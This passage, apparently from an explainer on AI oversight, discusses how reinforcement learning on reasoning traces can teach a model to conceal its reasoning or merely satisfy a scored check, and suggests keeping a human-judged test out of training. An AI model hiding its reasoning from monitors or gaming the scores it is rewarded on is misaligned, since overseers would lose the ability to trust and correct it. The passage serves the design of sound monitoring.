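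Leaving traces alone avoids directly teaching concealment, but it does not stop drift, as R1-Zero's mixed languages show. A developer can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning on readable traces before reinforcement learning, then rewarding at most the form of the model's reasoning, such as language consistency. The model then starts out readable and is not penalised for any particular admission, though its reasoning could still drift over a long enough run. Any score used in the reward also becomes less useful as a test, because the model has learned to satisfy it. The developer would therefore need another check that is kept out of training, such as asking people to work out from the trace what the model did.
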